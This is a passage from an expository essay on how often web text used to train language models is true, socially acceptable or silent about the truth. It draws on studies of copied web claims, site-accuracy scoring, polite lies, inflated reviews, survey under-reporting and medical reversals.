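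Copying also happens in news. Srivastava describes how a 2002 *Chicago Tribune* story about the bankruptcy of United Airlines resurfaced on the website of the *Sun-Sentinel*, another newspaper, and spread from there to Google News and Bloomberg. The airline's share price fell from $12.50 to $3. Anyone counting outlets would have counted this one years-old report several times.

Copies matter for the acceptability account because they make a claim more frequent without anyone having considered it. Removing duplicates before training does not catch a wrong departure time copied across pages that otherwise differ.

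### Knowledge-Based Trust

*Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues at Google, 2015) applied similar reasoning to the web at large. It defined a site's accuracy as the probability that a claim the site makes is correct. Sixteen programs extracted three-part claims, such as "Barack Obama, nationality, USA", from web pages. The method then estimated which claims were true from the accuracy of the sites that made them, and each site's accuracy from the truth of its claims. It started with a guess and repeated the two steps several times.

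The paper works through one round with Obama's nationality. Four pages give USA and two give Kenya. Suppose each page has an accuracy *A* of 0.6 and there are *n* = 10 possible false answers. Each page that supports an answer multiplies that answer's weight by

*nA* / (1 − *A*) = 10 × 0.6 / 0.4 = 15

USA therefore has a weight of 15⁴, or 50,625, and Kenya has 15², or 225. The nine nationalities that no page mentions have a weight of 1 each. Dividing by the total gives USA a probability of 0.995 and Kenya 0.004. The method then sets each site's accuracy to the average probability of the facts it states. This lowers the scores of the two pages that gave Kenya, so their votes count for less on other facts.

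The extraction programs also make mistakes. In the same example, five programs of varying quality extract USA and Kenya 12 times each from these pages and two others that don't mention Obama's nationality, so a simple count would produce a tie. The method therefore also estimates each program's reliability, so that a program's misreading doesn't count against the website.

Copying can still make the method give the wrong answer. If three more pages copied the claim about Kenya, five pages would support it against four, and the same calculation would give Kenya a probability of 94%. Dong and colleagues acknowledged that detecting copies among billions of web sources needed more work.

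The method used 2.8 billion extracted facts to score 119 million pages and 5.6 million websites. Of these websites, 52% scored above 0.8, meaning the method estimated that more than four in five of their facts were correct. Scores clustered around 0.8, which was also the method's default starting value, so the cluster may partly reflect that default. Most of the 26 million websites in the collection have no score, because a site was scored only if it had at least five facts that the programs seemed to have extracted correctly.

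The scores were almost unrelated to PageRank, Google's measure of how many links a page has from other well-linked pages. To check the difference, the researchers examined 100 websites with accuracy scores above 0.9 and judged 85 of them trustworthy. Only 20 of those 85 had a PageRank above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Of 15 popular gossip sites they also examined, 14 were in the top 15% of websites by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for accuracy. Forums also often scored badly. On Yahoo's question-and-answer site, for example, one user wrote that the Welsh actress Catherine Zeta-Jones was from New Zealand.

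Common Crawl chooses pages by harmonic centrality, a score that, like PageRank, depends on links. If harmonic centrality is as weakly related to accuracy as PageRank was, collecting more pages from well-linked sites does little to make the training text more accurate.

Knowledge-Based Trust is better at identifying websites that differ from the consensus than at finding accepted claims that are false, a task for which it is poorly suited. It infers truth mainly from agreement among sites, although in some versions the researchers set the starting scores with Freebase, a large database of facts. If nearly every page said that humans have five senses, a physiology site that gave a larger number would get a lower score for it.

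### Newer measurements

The data in both studies are more than a decade old and cover simple facts with a single right answer. A more recent study covers ordinary prose, but only on Wikipedia. In *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) took a random sample of 700 short statements from the English Wikipedia of November 2024. A system built on a language model searched the rest of the encyclopaedia for contradictions and flagged 44 statements. Human reviewers confirmed 23 of these, or 3.3% of the sample, with a margin of error of 1.7 points at 99% confidence. The true rate is probably higher, because the system can miss contradictions.

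In one contradiction, an article gives 1515 as the year François de Bourbon-Montpensier received a French title, but a table elsewhere lists the title as created in 1492, the year he was born. More than half of the contradictions in a larger Wikipedia collection that the researchers assembled involved numbers, and many of these were off by exactly one. The contradiction rate was higher in history articles (17.7%) than in mathematics articles (5.6%). Both rates are well above the overall 3.3%, so they probably come from a different count, and only their order is safe to use.

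If every contradiction pairs one true statement with one false one, about half of the 3.3% of statements involved in contradictions are false, or 1.6% of all statements. The total error rate would also include errors that nothing else on Wikipedia contradicts, and an error that everyone accepts is the least likely to have been contradicted.

Semnani and colleagues also examined FEVEROUS, a widely used dataset of claims that annotators checked against Wikipedia. They found that 7.3% of the claims labelled "supported" conflict with something else on Wikipedia, so another annotator could have labelled them "refuted". Even if only some of these labels are wrong, a search for rare cases where truth and social acceptability diverge could turn up more labelling errors than real divergences.

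The web has changed since 2011. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, ran detection programs on 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl and corrected for the programs' known error rates. They estimate that about 24% of eligible pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited, compared with almost none before 2022. The share was 11.6% on the best-connected websites, such as WordPress.org and the Internet Archive, and 27.5% on the least connected, which include small businesses and personal sites. It was growing by about eight percentage points a year.

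Visokay and colleagues did not measure accuracy, and AI-edited text may be more accurate than what it replaces. But AI editing makes it harder to judge a claim by counting the pages that agree on it. If a popular model has a date wrong, thousands of pages may repeat the error in different words, with no shared layout, supplier or sentence to reveal the common origin. The shared error would suggest copying only to someone who already knew the date was wrong.

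### Unreliable news in training text

*RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) examined where the text came from in the corpus used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and in OpenWebText, an open imitation of that corpus. Both consist of pages that users of the forum site Reddit had linked to. For OpenWebText, the post containing the link needed a score of at least three from other users, so each page had received a little approval in some Reddit community.

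The researchers matched the web addresses to published ratings of how factual news sites are. At least 12% (about 272,000) of the rated news documents that appeared in both corpora came from sites of low or mixed reliability. The 12% may instead be a share of all the documents the two corpora had in common, since there were about 2.3 million of these and 272,000 is roughly 12% of that number. If so, the share among rated news would be higher.

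*Sub-Standards and Mal-Practices* (2023) counts links submitted to about 57,000 Reddit communities. Users submitted 633,585 links to a set of unreliable news sites and 7,546,917 to a set of reliable ones, so 7.7% of the links went to unreliable sites. This is lower than 12%, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the 12% includes sites of mixed reliability, and because a link can appear many times on Reddit while the page it points to enters a corpus once.

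Neither figure is the share of claims that are false, because an unreliable news site may print correct football scores and still misreport a vaccine trial. Suppose unreliable sites supply 12% of the documents, and 20% of the claims in those documents are false, compared with 2% in the rest. If all documents make equally many claims, then 4.2% of all claims are false. Both figures are also best treated as historical, because Reddit links are a much smaller source than today's crawls, and developers now filter and reweight their text far more than they did for GPT-2.

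### Which sites block AI crawlers

News sites now have some control over whether their articles reach a training corpus. A site can use a file called robots.txt to ask particular crawlers to stay away. Crawlers don't have to comply, but the main AI crawlers generally do.

*Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) used ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check to compare 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable ones completely blocked at least one AI crawler, against 9.1% of the misinformation sites. In September 2023, the figures were 23% and 4.6%.

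The effect on training text depends most on CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler, because so many developers use the archive it builds. By May 2025, 48.3% of reputable sites disallowed CCBot, up from 4.8% in September 2023. Among misinformation sites, the share rose from 1.0% to 3.1%. If reputable sites publish 95 of every 100 news pages, sites that disallow CCBot publish as much as those that don't, and CCBot complies, then about 49 of the 95 reputable pages remain, along with nearly all of the five misinformation pages. Misinformation's share of the pages therefore rises from 5% to 9%.

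This calculation is only illustrative, because Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues did not examine training data, and blocking does not remove pages that Common Crawl had already archived. Robots.txt files also show only part of the blocking. When the researchers sent requests under the name of ClaudeBot, a crawler run by the AI company Anthropic, 24.8% of reputable sites and 25.6% of misinformation sites refused to serve the page. For another Anthropic crawler, the figures were 18.0% and 10.2%. The difference between the two kinds of site is therefore smaller in practice than their robots.txt files suggest, at least for some crawlers.

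Selective blocking could weaken the link between truth and frequency in the crawl without changing public opinion. A true claim that most newspapers print and most readers accept would become rarer in the training text, while a rumour that reputable papers ignore would keep nearly all of its pages. A model that only follows frequency would move away from both the truth and what newspaper readers find acceptable.

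### What an agreement rate counts

In the flight data, the most common value was right on 86% of items, but the average site was right on only 80%. These two rates can differ much more. If eight in ten sites give the right time for each flight, the most common value is always right, yet one statement in five is false. Pretraining exposes a model to individual statements, so the 80% figure is closer to the accuracy of the text used in pretraining. The 86% figure is closer to the share of claims on which the majority is right.

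The best available estimate, from the counts without copies, is that the claim most sites make is true for 92% or 93% of items. This applies to simple facts in 2011 that many websites stated and a computer could compare. The remaining 7% or 8% is not the rate at which truth and social acceptability diverge, because some of it comes from ambiguous definitions and stale data, and no community is attached to a wrong arrival time. A passenger who noticed that error would complain and the site would correct it, but a teacher would probably accept a pupil's false statement that people have five senses.

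The rate could also be higher than 7% or 8% for other kinds of claim, because facts about flights have an official source that anyone can consult, and nobody is offended by them. To measure the rate properly, researchers would have to draw claims at random from web pages, check whether each is true, and find out whether members of a named community object to it. They would also have to count each claim once, however many pages repeat it, and report separately how often it appears.

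## Studies of everyday speech: polite falsehoods

A false statement about a friend's poem or cooking is often more acceptable than a true one, because the truth can hurt the friend's feelings. In 1987 the linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson explained this in terms of "face", the image of themselves that people want others to respect. People want others to approve of them and not to impose on them. Speakers satisfy the wish for approval with compliments and shows of interest, and they avoid imposing with hedges and indirect requests, such as "Would you mind closing the window?" Criticism threatens the listener's face and sometimes the critic's, so people soften it, leave it out or say something false instead.

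### Why a terrible poem "wasn't terrible"

Brown and Levinson's account doesn't predict when a speaker will lie, hint or tell the truth. Yoon, Tessler and colleagues (2020), in *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals*, built a mathematical model that does. Suppose Bob recites a poem and asks Ann, who knows a lot about poetry, how good it was. Ann thinks it deserves zero hearts out of three. In the model, each possible reply *w* has a score:

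*U*(*w*) = ω₁ ln *P*(*s* | *w*) + ω₂ E[*V* | *w*] + ω₃ ln *P*(φ | *w*) − *C*(*w*)

The first term measures how informative the reply is, where *P*(*s* | *w*) is the probability Bob gives to Ann's real opinion after hearing her. The second measures kindness by the number of hearts Bob will think she gave him. The third measures Ann's own image, and rises with the probability that Bob credits her with the mix of motives φ she wants him to see, such as caring about both honesty and his feelings. *C* is a small penalty for longer replies, and the ω's are weights. Ann is more likely to choose a reply with a higher score.

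The table shows this calculation for three replies, leaving out the penalty for length. Yoon and colleagues estimated the weights (0.36, 0.11 and 0.54) for people trying to be both informative and kind. The other numbers are illustrative.

| Ann's reply | Probability Bob gives to zero hearts | Hearts Bob expects | Probability Bob gives to Ann being both honest and kind | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
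| "It was terrible" | 0.90 | 0.1 | 0.05 | −1.64 |
| "It wasn't terrible" | 0.10 | 1.5 | 0.50 | −1.04 |
| "It was amazing" | 0.02 | 2.8 | 0.10 | −2.34 |

"It wasn't terrible" scores highest, mainly because of the third term. If Ann cared only about being informative and kind, "It was terrible" would score highest in this example whenever information had more than about 41% of the weight, and "It was amazing" would score highest otherwise.

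Yoon and colleagues tested the model on 202 people in the United States. Each read 12 scenarios like this one, imagined a speaker who wanted to be informative, kind or both, and chose a reply by combining "was" or "wasn't" with "terrible", "bad", "good" or "amazing". For bad performances, people chose "wasn't" most often when the speaker wanted to be both. The data were at least 50,000 times more probable under the full model than under the next best version, which left out kindness. Limiting people to eight replies probably makes this phrasing look more common than it is. Zhao and Hawkins (2025), in *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, let people and language models answer similar scenarios in their own words. Of the 1,248 replies, 527 described the performance with an adjective, as the eight replies had, and only 35 of those used a polite negative.

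If Ann tells Bob that a terrible poem "wasn't terrible," her statement is literally false. But Bob may guess that she is being kind and conclude that the poem was poor, so he learns something true from it. If she says "It was amazing" and he believes her, he will be misled.

### How often people tell polite lies

For *Lying in Everyday Life*, DePaulo, Kashy and colleagues (1996) asked 77 college students and 70 other adults to keep a diary for a week, recording every lie they told and every social interaction that lasted at least ten minutes. The students told an average of 1.96 lies a day and the other adults 0.97, or about one lie in every three interactions for students and one in five for the others. A lie was any intentional attempt to mislead, however small, but participants did not have to record saying "fine" when asked how they were, so the diaries leave out what may be the most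 common polite falsehood.

About a quarter of the lies in each group were for someone else's benefit. One participant told a woman having chemotherapy that she looked well, to avoid worrying her. But this category also included a lie about a price that made money for the speaker's company, so not every lie in it was polite. Faked feelings may be a better measure of polite lying. People pretended to like something more than they did, or to mind something less, in 25% of the students' lies and 24% of the other adults'. They faked a negative feeling in only 3% and 1%, respectively. By either measure, students typically told about one polite lie every two days, and the other adults about one every four days.

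People vary widely around these averages. Serota, Levine and Boster (2010), in *The Prevalence of Lying in America*, surveyed 1,000 American adults and found an average of 1.65 lies in the previous 24 hours. But 60% of respondents reported no lies, and 5.3% told half of the total. A survey of a single day can't show whether those people lie every day or had an unusual day. Serota, Levine and Tony Docan-Morgan therefore followed more than 630 people for three months. UAB News (2021) reports that about three-quarters of them told between zero and two lies a day, while about 6% averaged more than six. Levine's *A Few Prolific Liars* lists studies of the same pattern in South Korea and Japan.

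Most lies ordinary people tell are small. According to Oakland University's summary of Serota's research, everyday liars tell about one white lie a day, such as pretending to like a present, and one big lie a week. At those rates, seven of every eight lies are white lies. These figures depend on people noticing and admitting their own lies.

In the diaries, only 1.3% of the students' interactions involving lies and 0.4% of the other adults' took place in writing, about the same as for interactions without lies. People write to each other far more now than in 1996, but private e-mails don't reach a web crawl, and there is little sign that writing encourages lies. Serota and colleagues cite a study of 28 students in which lies were most frequent on the telephone and least frequent in e-mail.

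### Reviews and other polite writing on the web

Reviews are the best-measured kind of polite writing on the web, because some sites also ask reviewers for their private opinions. On one large online labour market, the share of workers with the highest possible rating rose from 33% to 85% in six years. Better work might have explained the rise, so Filippas, Horton and Golden (2019), in *Reputation Inflation*, looked for measures of satisfaction that employers had less reason to inflate. For ten months the site collected a second rating that neither workers nor other employers could see. These private ratings fell while the public ratings for the same jobs rose. Of the employers who said privately that they would definitely not hire a worker again, 28.4% publicly gave that worker four stars or more.

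Filippas and colleagues also measured the written comments. They trained a program on early reviews to predict the star rating from the comment, then applied it to later reviews. The comments had become warmer, but not enough to explain the rise in stars, and the researchers attribute more than half of that rise to lower standards. When the site began showing employers averages of the private ratings, those ratings started to rise too, while the tone of the comments hardly changed. Some employers told the site they feared retaliation, and others said they didn't want to harm the worker. Only the second motive is politeness, so some of the 28.4% reflects self-protection.

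An inflated rating is also not always false. If nearly everyone gets five stars, readers learn that five stars means "satisfactory" and four means something went wrong. The words in a review are closer to a claim that can be true or false, and a language model learns mostly from the words. On the labour market, the written comments were less inflated than the stars.

Public reviews on Airbnb, a site for renting rooms and homes, outright contradict guests' private opinions much less often. Fradkin, Grewal and colleagues (2015) found in *Bias and Reciprocity in Online Reviews*, a draft paper based on the company's own data, that 97% of guests who left a review also recommended the place when asked anonymously. Of those who did not recommend it, 6% still gave it five stars publicly. If the other 3% of reviewers would not recommend the place, such contradictions make up about two reviews in a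 thousand. Polite exaggeration must be more common than that, because this count misses guests who found a stay mediocre but would still recommend it and gave it five stars.

Personal contact with the host seems to affect ratings. When the same host let both whole homes and single rooms, guests in single rooms were more likely to have met the host and more likely to give four or five stars to a place they would not recommend. Some unhappy guests left no review, which kept their criticism off the web without adding a false claim. One explained that they did not want to "mar" the hosts' reputation.

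Comparing average ratings between sites is less informative. In *A First Look at Online Reputation on Airbnb*, Zervas, Proserpio and Byers found that Airbnb properties averaged 4.7 stars and hotels on TripAdvisor averaged 3.8. But holiday rentals on TripAdvisor averaged 4.6 in 2015, so most of the gap probably comes from the type of property. Among properties listed on both sites, 14% more had at least 4.5 stars on Airbnb than on TripAdvisor.

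Polite inflation is harder to measure in other kinds of writing. Few reference letters reach the web, since employers usually send them privately. Obituaries are public, but nobody collects the family's private opinion of the dead person for comparison. The writer can also flatter the person without saying anything false, for example by leaving out a conviction for fraud. Customer-service replies sometimes make factual claims, as when a company apologises for "unusually high call volumes" all year round, but only the company's records could show that the claim is false.

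### Santa Claus

Santa Claus differs from these cases because his existence is a question of fact, and adults agree that he isn't real. Together, they tell children that he is. In 1897 the *New York Sun* assured an eight-year-old reader, Virginia O'Hanlon, that he existed. Every Christmas Eve, the North American air defence command, NORAD, publishes the position of his sleigh. A visitor who wrote on a children's website that parents buy the presents would probably get complaints, and the site might delete the comment. Encyclopaedias, however, describe Santa as a legend, and parents on forums discuss when to tell their children the truth.

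Whether it is acceptable to say that Santa exists depends on the audience, although the truth does not. Suppose half of the pages about whether Santa exists are for children and half are for adults, and that 95% of the children's pages say he exists but only 5% of the adults' pages do. A model that doesn't distinguish between the audiences can do no better than give each answer a probability of 0.5, for an average loss of 1 bit. A model that does can reduce its loss to 0.29 bits, so training on prediction favours learning both answers and when each is appropriate.

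Santa is therefore a convenient test of whether a model's internal signal stays the same when the audience changes, for example from a six-year-old's letter to an essay on folklore. But a signal that passed this test might separate fiction from fact in general but not false claims from true ones in other areas.

### What a polite sentence reveals about a model

Ann's "It wasn't terrible" is poor evidence about what a language model tracks, even if the model would have written the same thing, because both accounts predict the accepted sentence. The same is true of "five" on the children's quiz page.

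Zhao and Hawkins show that language models can produce polite replies when they are told the truth. They gave models the scenarios from Yoon and colleagues' experiment, including the number of hearts the performance deserved and the speaker's goal. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the correlation between the model's choices and people's was 0.66 before post-training and 0.73 after. For the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, the figures were 0.65 and 0.66. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama base model, the correlation was only 0.11. Larger models therefore seem to learn much of this skill before post-training. But the prompt told the models what the speaker thought, so the experiment doesn't show that they could infer it.

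Instructions can change how language models balance honesty and kindness. In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) fitted Yoon and colleagues' formula to the replies of several models. Telling the models to be informative or kind shifted the weights in the expected direction, and more than the same goals shifted people's weights. In a separate comparison of eight ways to train smaller models, the starting model appeared to affect the weights more than the feedback data did. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of web text, because the starting models had already been through post-training, which can itself teach flattery.

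Most polite falsehoods are also hard to use in a test because nobody can reliably label them as false. If a stranger comments "Your poem was lovely!" on a blog, neither a researcher nor a model can usually tell whether the stranger meant it. Santa Claus and other shared pretences avoid this problem, but there are few of them.

No published study appears to have measured what share of training text consists of polite falsehoods. The diary rates don't provide this figure because they count lies per person per day, and most of those lies were spoken. The nearest measure is the comparison of public and private opinions in reviews, but it covers only two websites and mostly concerns star ratings. To measure the share directly, researchers would have to sample sentences of praise, thanks and reassurance from a training corpus and ask the writers in confidence whether the sentences were true.

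## Surveys and word counts: true claims that people avoid stating

Besides adding polite falsehoods to the web, people keep some true claims off it out of manners or fear. A true claim may also be missing because it is too obvious to mention, such as that people have spleens, or because it is private, such as the blood group of a stranger who has no reason to publish it. It is a taboo fact only if people avoid stating it because they expect a penalty. All three kinds of claim are rare in text, so counting how often a claim appears can't distinguish them. They differ in how people react when somebody states them.

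### Facts too obvious to write down

Reporting bias is the mismatch between how often things happen and how often people write about them. In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, Gordon and Van Durme (2013) measured it with counts from about a trillion words of web text that Google had gathered by 2006. "Murdered" appears 2,843,529 times, "breathed" 725,034 times and "blinked" 390,692 times. "Was late" is 15 times as common as "was on time". Phrases like "my eyes" are about 390 times as common as phrases like "my spleen", although nearly everyone has both.

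Their crash figures show how large the distortion can be. The last column below gives mentions per crash. This ratio is only a rough guide, because the mentions cover crashes from any year and country.

| | Crashes in the US, 2006 | Mentions in web text | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Plane | 83 | 603,933 | 7,276 |

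Per mile travelled, motorcycles crash about 650 times as often as planes, but someone who judged danger from these mentions would think planes crash more often.

Gordon and Van Durme give two main reasons why writers leave true things unsaid. Writers omit what readers already know, which the philosopher Paul Grice described as a rule of conversation, and they prefer to write about what interests people. But text can still imply obvious facts. "Both my legs hurt" implies that the speaker has two legs, and "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses often break.

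Colours are a convenient test of whether models pick up such traces, since everyone knows that bananas are yellow but few people write it. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) compared the colours mentioned in large collections of text with the colours people gave when asked. By most measures, text matched people's answers less closely for objects with one usual colour than for objects with several. Earlier studies had found that small models such as GPT-2 exaggerate this bias. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-3 and PaLM, a large model from Google, in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* and concluded that very large models can overcome some of it. This is evidence against the simplest frequency explanation, that a model only repeats the word pairs it has seen most often.

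Greater size does not always help. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) examined models trained on pictures and their captions. The models did badly at the kinds of reasoning that need information caption writers regularly leave out. Giving the writers clearer instructions looked more promising than increasing scale. People have the same trouble when words are their only source. According to studies cited in *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022), blind people's beliefs about the colours of animals reflect how little sighted people say about those colours.

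### Votes that people hide

The economist Timur Kuran coined the term "preference falsification" for responding to social pressure by misrepresenting what one wants. *Private truths, public lies* (Kuran, 1995) gives the example of a dinner guest who finds the food bland but tells the host it is delicious. The guest could also say nothing, which would leave the truth unstated without adding a false claim.

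Private opinions usually leave no record to check survey answers against. Votes are an exception, because each ballot is secret but the total is public. In November 2011, Mississippi voted on an amendment declaring that life begins at conception. A poll the day before found that 44% of likely voters planned to oppose it, and 57.6% of voters did. Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro, in *An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions*, then telephoned people from 19 counties who had voted. The official "no" share in those counties was 65.3%. When interviewers asked directly, 30.5% said they had voted "no" and 45.4% said "yes". The others refused to answer, didn't know or said they hadn't voted. Among those who reported a vote, the "no" share was 40%, 25 points below the official share.

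A list experiment lets people answer without revealing their own vote. The interviewers read one group four things a person might have done in the past two years, such as paying dues to a union or voting for the Republican governor, and asked only how many applied. A second group, chosen at random, heard the same list plus "voted 'yes'" on the amendment. The first group's average was 1.544 and the second's was 2.106. The groups should otherwise be alike, so the extra item accounts for the difference:

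2.106 − 1.544 = 0.562

So about 56.2% had voted "yes" and 43.8% "no". The estimate is closer to the truth than the direct answers, but only by about four points, and its margin of error runs from 31% to 57%. The method also fails to hide some answers, since anyone in the second group who answers "none" reveals a "no" vote. A statistical check suggested that the extra item had changed how people answered the rest of the list.

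Randomised response did better. Each person tossed a coin in secret and said "yes" if it came up heads or if they had voted "yes". If π is the share who voted "yes", the expected share of "yes" answers is

½ + ½π

The observed share was 0.685, so π is 0.37 and the "no" share is 63%, close to the official figure. Some of this accuracy may be luck. When interviewers asked about an earlier practice toss, 65% of those who answered reported heads, so some people had probably not tossed a coin. Allowing for that lowers the estimate to 55%, which is still closer to the official figure than the result of the direct question.

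Some Swiss voters seem to hide opinions that go against the left. Funk (2013), in *How Accurate Are Surveyed Preferences for Public Policies?*, compared the anonymous results of 184 national votes between 1987 and 2007 with what people told telephone interviewers two or three weeks after each vote. The largest gap concerned a law to improve conditions for working mothers, which 72% of respondents said they had supported but only 55% of voters had. The surveys generally overstated agreement with the left-wing party's recommendations. Some of the gap could arise because people who agree to be interviewed vote differently from those who don't. But when Funk compared votes held on the same day, and so with the same respondents, the leftward tilt appeared only on issues people thought important, which suggests that some of them lied.

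### Drinking surveys and alcohol sales

Sales records provide a check on what people say in surveys. According to *Drinking pattern is more strongly associated with under-reporting of alcohol consumption*, the drinking people report in surveys typically adds up to 40–60% of the alcohol sold. In 2010, adults in Great Britain reported drinking an average of 11.5 units a week, while UK sales came to 20.4 units per adult. *Validation of survey information on smoking and alcohol consumption against import statistics* found that surveys in Greenland matched imports well for cigarettes, but the reported amount of alcohol had to be multiplied by 2.3 to 2.5 to match.

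Shame is only one possible reason that surveys undercount drinking. Heavy drinkers may also be harder to reach, and people forget drinks. *Bayesian modelling of population trends in alcohol consumption* reports that South African surveys captured between 25.6% and 72.7% of consumption, and honesty is unlikely to have varied that much between surveys. A Spanish comparison points more towards shame. *Estimating average alcohol consumption in the population using multiple sources* found that in 2011 people's reported purchases covered 66.3% of estimated consumption, but their reported drinking only 28.0%. People seem more willing to report what they bought than what they drank, although purchases are also easier to remember.

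The taboo here is on personal claims, such as telling a doctor or an employer, "I drink forty units a week." Anyone can say that the British drink more than they admit, and newspapers often do.

### Professors and disputed conclusions

Researchers have also asked academics which conclusions they avoid discussing. Clark, Fjeldmark and colleagues (2024), in *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors*, interviewed 41 scholars to identify ten conclusions that psychologists consider taboo. In late 2021 they invited 4,603 professors to take an anonymous survey, and 470 answered at least some of it. The professors rated their confidence in each conclusion from 0 (certain it is false) to 100 (certain it is true), and how reluctant they would be to share their view, for example at a conference.

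For every conclusion, some professors answered 0 and others 100. Average confidence was 52 for the claim that the social sciences discriminate against conservatives and 59 for the claim that academia discriminates against Black people. Average reluctance to speak ranged from 26 to 50. For nine of the ten conclusions, professors who were more confident that the claim was true were also more reluctant to speak. The exception was the claim about discrimination against Black people, where professors who doubted it were more reluctant. The professors worried most about attacks on social media. Tenured professors censored themselves as much as untenured ones.

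The survey measures beliefs, and Clark and colleagues make no claim about which of the ten conclusions are true, so it can't show that any of them is a taboo fact. It does suggest that what psychologists say at conferences and on social media is a biased sample of what they think, whether or not the conclusions are true. Even this is tentative, because only one in ten of those invited took part and the most fearful may have stayed away. The results also come from one discipline in one country, and taboos change over time.

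### How often people hide the truth

*When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020) provides the broadest measure, comparing 264 list experiments with direct questions on the same subjects. Where researchers expected people to hide something, estimates from direct questions were an average of four percentage points lower than those from list experiments. The gap was eight points for selling one's vote and near zero for prejudice about race, religion or sexual orientation. Where researchers expected people to exaggerate, estimates from direct questions were an average of 12 points higher, partly because people under authoritarian governments overstate their support for those governments.

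A gap of four percentage points can represent a large share of the people with something to hide. If 20% of a population has taken a bribe and 16% admit it, one in five bribe-takers is hiding it. The share is higher for some subjects. Blair and colleagues cite a review in which 30–70% of drug users identified by clinical tests under-reported their use. List experiments may also miss much of the hiding; the one in Mississippi recovered about four of the 25 missing points.

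On the other hand, researchers run list experiments on subjects they already suspect are sensitive. Funk's Swiss data cover every kind of national vote, from farming to the army. The average gap was 4.7 points, and about half of the votes showed no statistically significant gap. These two averages are the best available guide to how rare it is for people to avoid stating true claims, but they measure how many people hide an answer. Nobody appears to have measured what share of true claims is taboo, and word counts alone can't provide that figure because claims missing from the text can't be counted.

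Blair and colleagues also expect people to hide an answer only if they have some audience in mind, believe that this audience could learn the answer and prefers a different one, and expect to suffer for disappointing it. If any of these conditions is missing, a fact may be private but it is not taboo.

### What silence teaches a model

A false statement directly raises the probability that a language model gives the wrong answer, whereas silence only leaves the model fewer examples of the right one. Suppose a thousand people know that a court convicted their late mayor of bribery, but only ten of them write about it and nobody writes that he was innocent. The best prediction is still that he took bribes, though the model may fail to learn this from so few pages.

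Silence distorts the reported result more when only one side keeps quiet. Suppose the people who answered the direct question in Mississippi were representative, and everyone who didn't report a vote had voted "no". Then about 65 of every 100 voters had voted "no", of whom 24 didn't report a vote and 11 said they had voted "yes". The 24 omissions alone would have lowered the "no" share of reported votes from 65% to 54%, and the 11 lies lowered it further, to 40%. A lie distorts the result more than an omission because it adds a false answer as well as removing a true one. A model trained to predict these answers would learn that most people had voted "yes".

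### Where the missing facts turn up

Other kinds of writing can fill some of the gaps. Gordon and Van Durme point out that reporting bias varies with genre, and a surgical journal mentions spleens far more often than a blog does. The Olmo 3 training mix, for example, includes a good deal of academic writing. Court records list the convictions that mourners leave out, but many are hard for a crawler to reach. PACER, the US federal courts' database, requires an account and charges by the page.

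Anonymous forums remove one of Blair and colleagues' conditions, because readers can't easily tell who is confessing. A drinker who understates his intake to his doctor may give the real figure on a forum. But forums have their own taboos, readers can rarely check a confession, and toxicity filters may remove some of these pages. Forums may restore some of what polite text omits, but no published study seems to have measured how much.

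For alcohol, at least, the technical literature contains both the polite answer and the true one. British adults report drinking 11.5 units a week, but shops and pubs sell them 20.4. A model trained on this literature could give both figures, while one trained only on people's accounts of their own drinking would have no basis for the higher figure.

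## Dated text: claims that were accepted and later found false

In 1930, biology textbooks gave the number of human chromosomes as 48. The zoologist Theophilus Painter had published that count in 1923, and it stood until 1956, when Joe Hin Tjio and Albert Levan counted 46. Outdated claims like this one test the two accounts better than polite falsehoods do, because old textbooks show what biologists accepted and later measurements show what was true. The textbook writers also believed what they wrote, so we don't have to guess their private opinions, as we would with someone praising a friend's poem. But an outdated claim can't show whether a model follows what people believed or what they could say without objection, because in this case the two were the same.

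A community has to be identified by date as well as name, because what its members accept can change. Truth and acceptability diverged among biologists in 1930, who accepted the false claim that humans have 48 chromosomes. Biologists today would correct it, so a model trained on today's web can reject the claim either because it is false or because it is no longer accepted.

### How often accepted claims fall

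Medicine offers some of the best counts of such claims, because researchers regularly run trials of treatments that doctors already use. When a randomised trial of an established practice comes out negative, researchers call it a medical reversal. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) found 396 reversals.

*The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* covers 1,542 randomised trials published in leading cancer journals between 2009 and 2018. Of these, 495 tested established practices, and 68 of those looked like reversals. The researchers then searched for reviews that pooled several trials of the same practice. Reviews confirmed 20 of the 68 reversals, refuted four and were inconclusive on three, and the other 41 had no such review. Dropping the four refuted cases leaves 64 reversals,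 or 13% of the established practices tested. If reviews of the other 41 refuted the same share as in the 27 reviewed cases, about six more would drop out and the rate would be 12%.

This probably overstates how often accepted medical claims are false, since researchers tend to test the practices they doubt. If they had tested only the most doubtful tenth of practices and all the others were sound, the overall rate would be 1.3%. *Recommendation Reversals in Gastroenterology Clinical Practice Guidelines* also points to a low rate. It examined 129 guidelines on digestive diseases that medical societies had issued in at least two versions between 1990 and 2019. In ten of them, the newer version advised against something the older one had recommended and offered no replacement, for a total of 11 reversals. A guideline usually makes many recommendations, so the share of recommendations reversed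 is much smaller than ten in 129, though the count leaves out advice that a society replaced with something better.

Neither rate applies to web text as a whole, because much of it contains claims that no experiment is likely to overturn, such as that Paris is the capital of France.

### Retracted papers and old web pages

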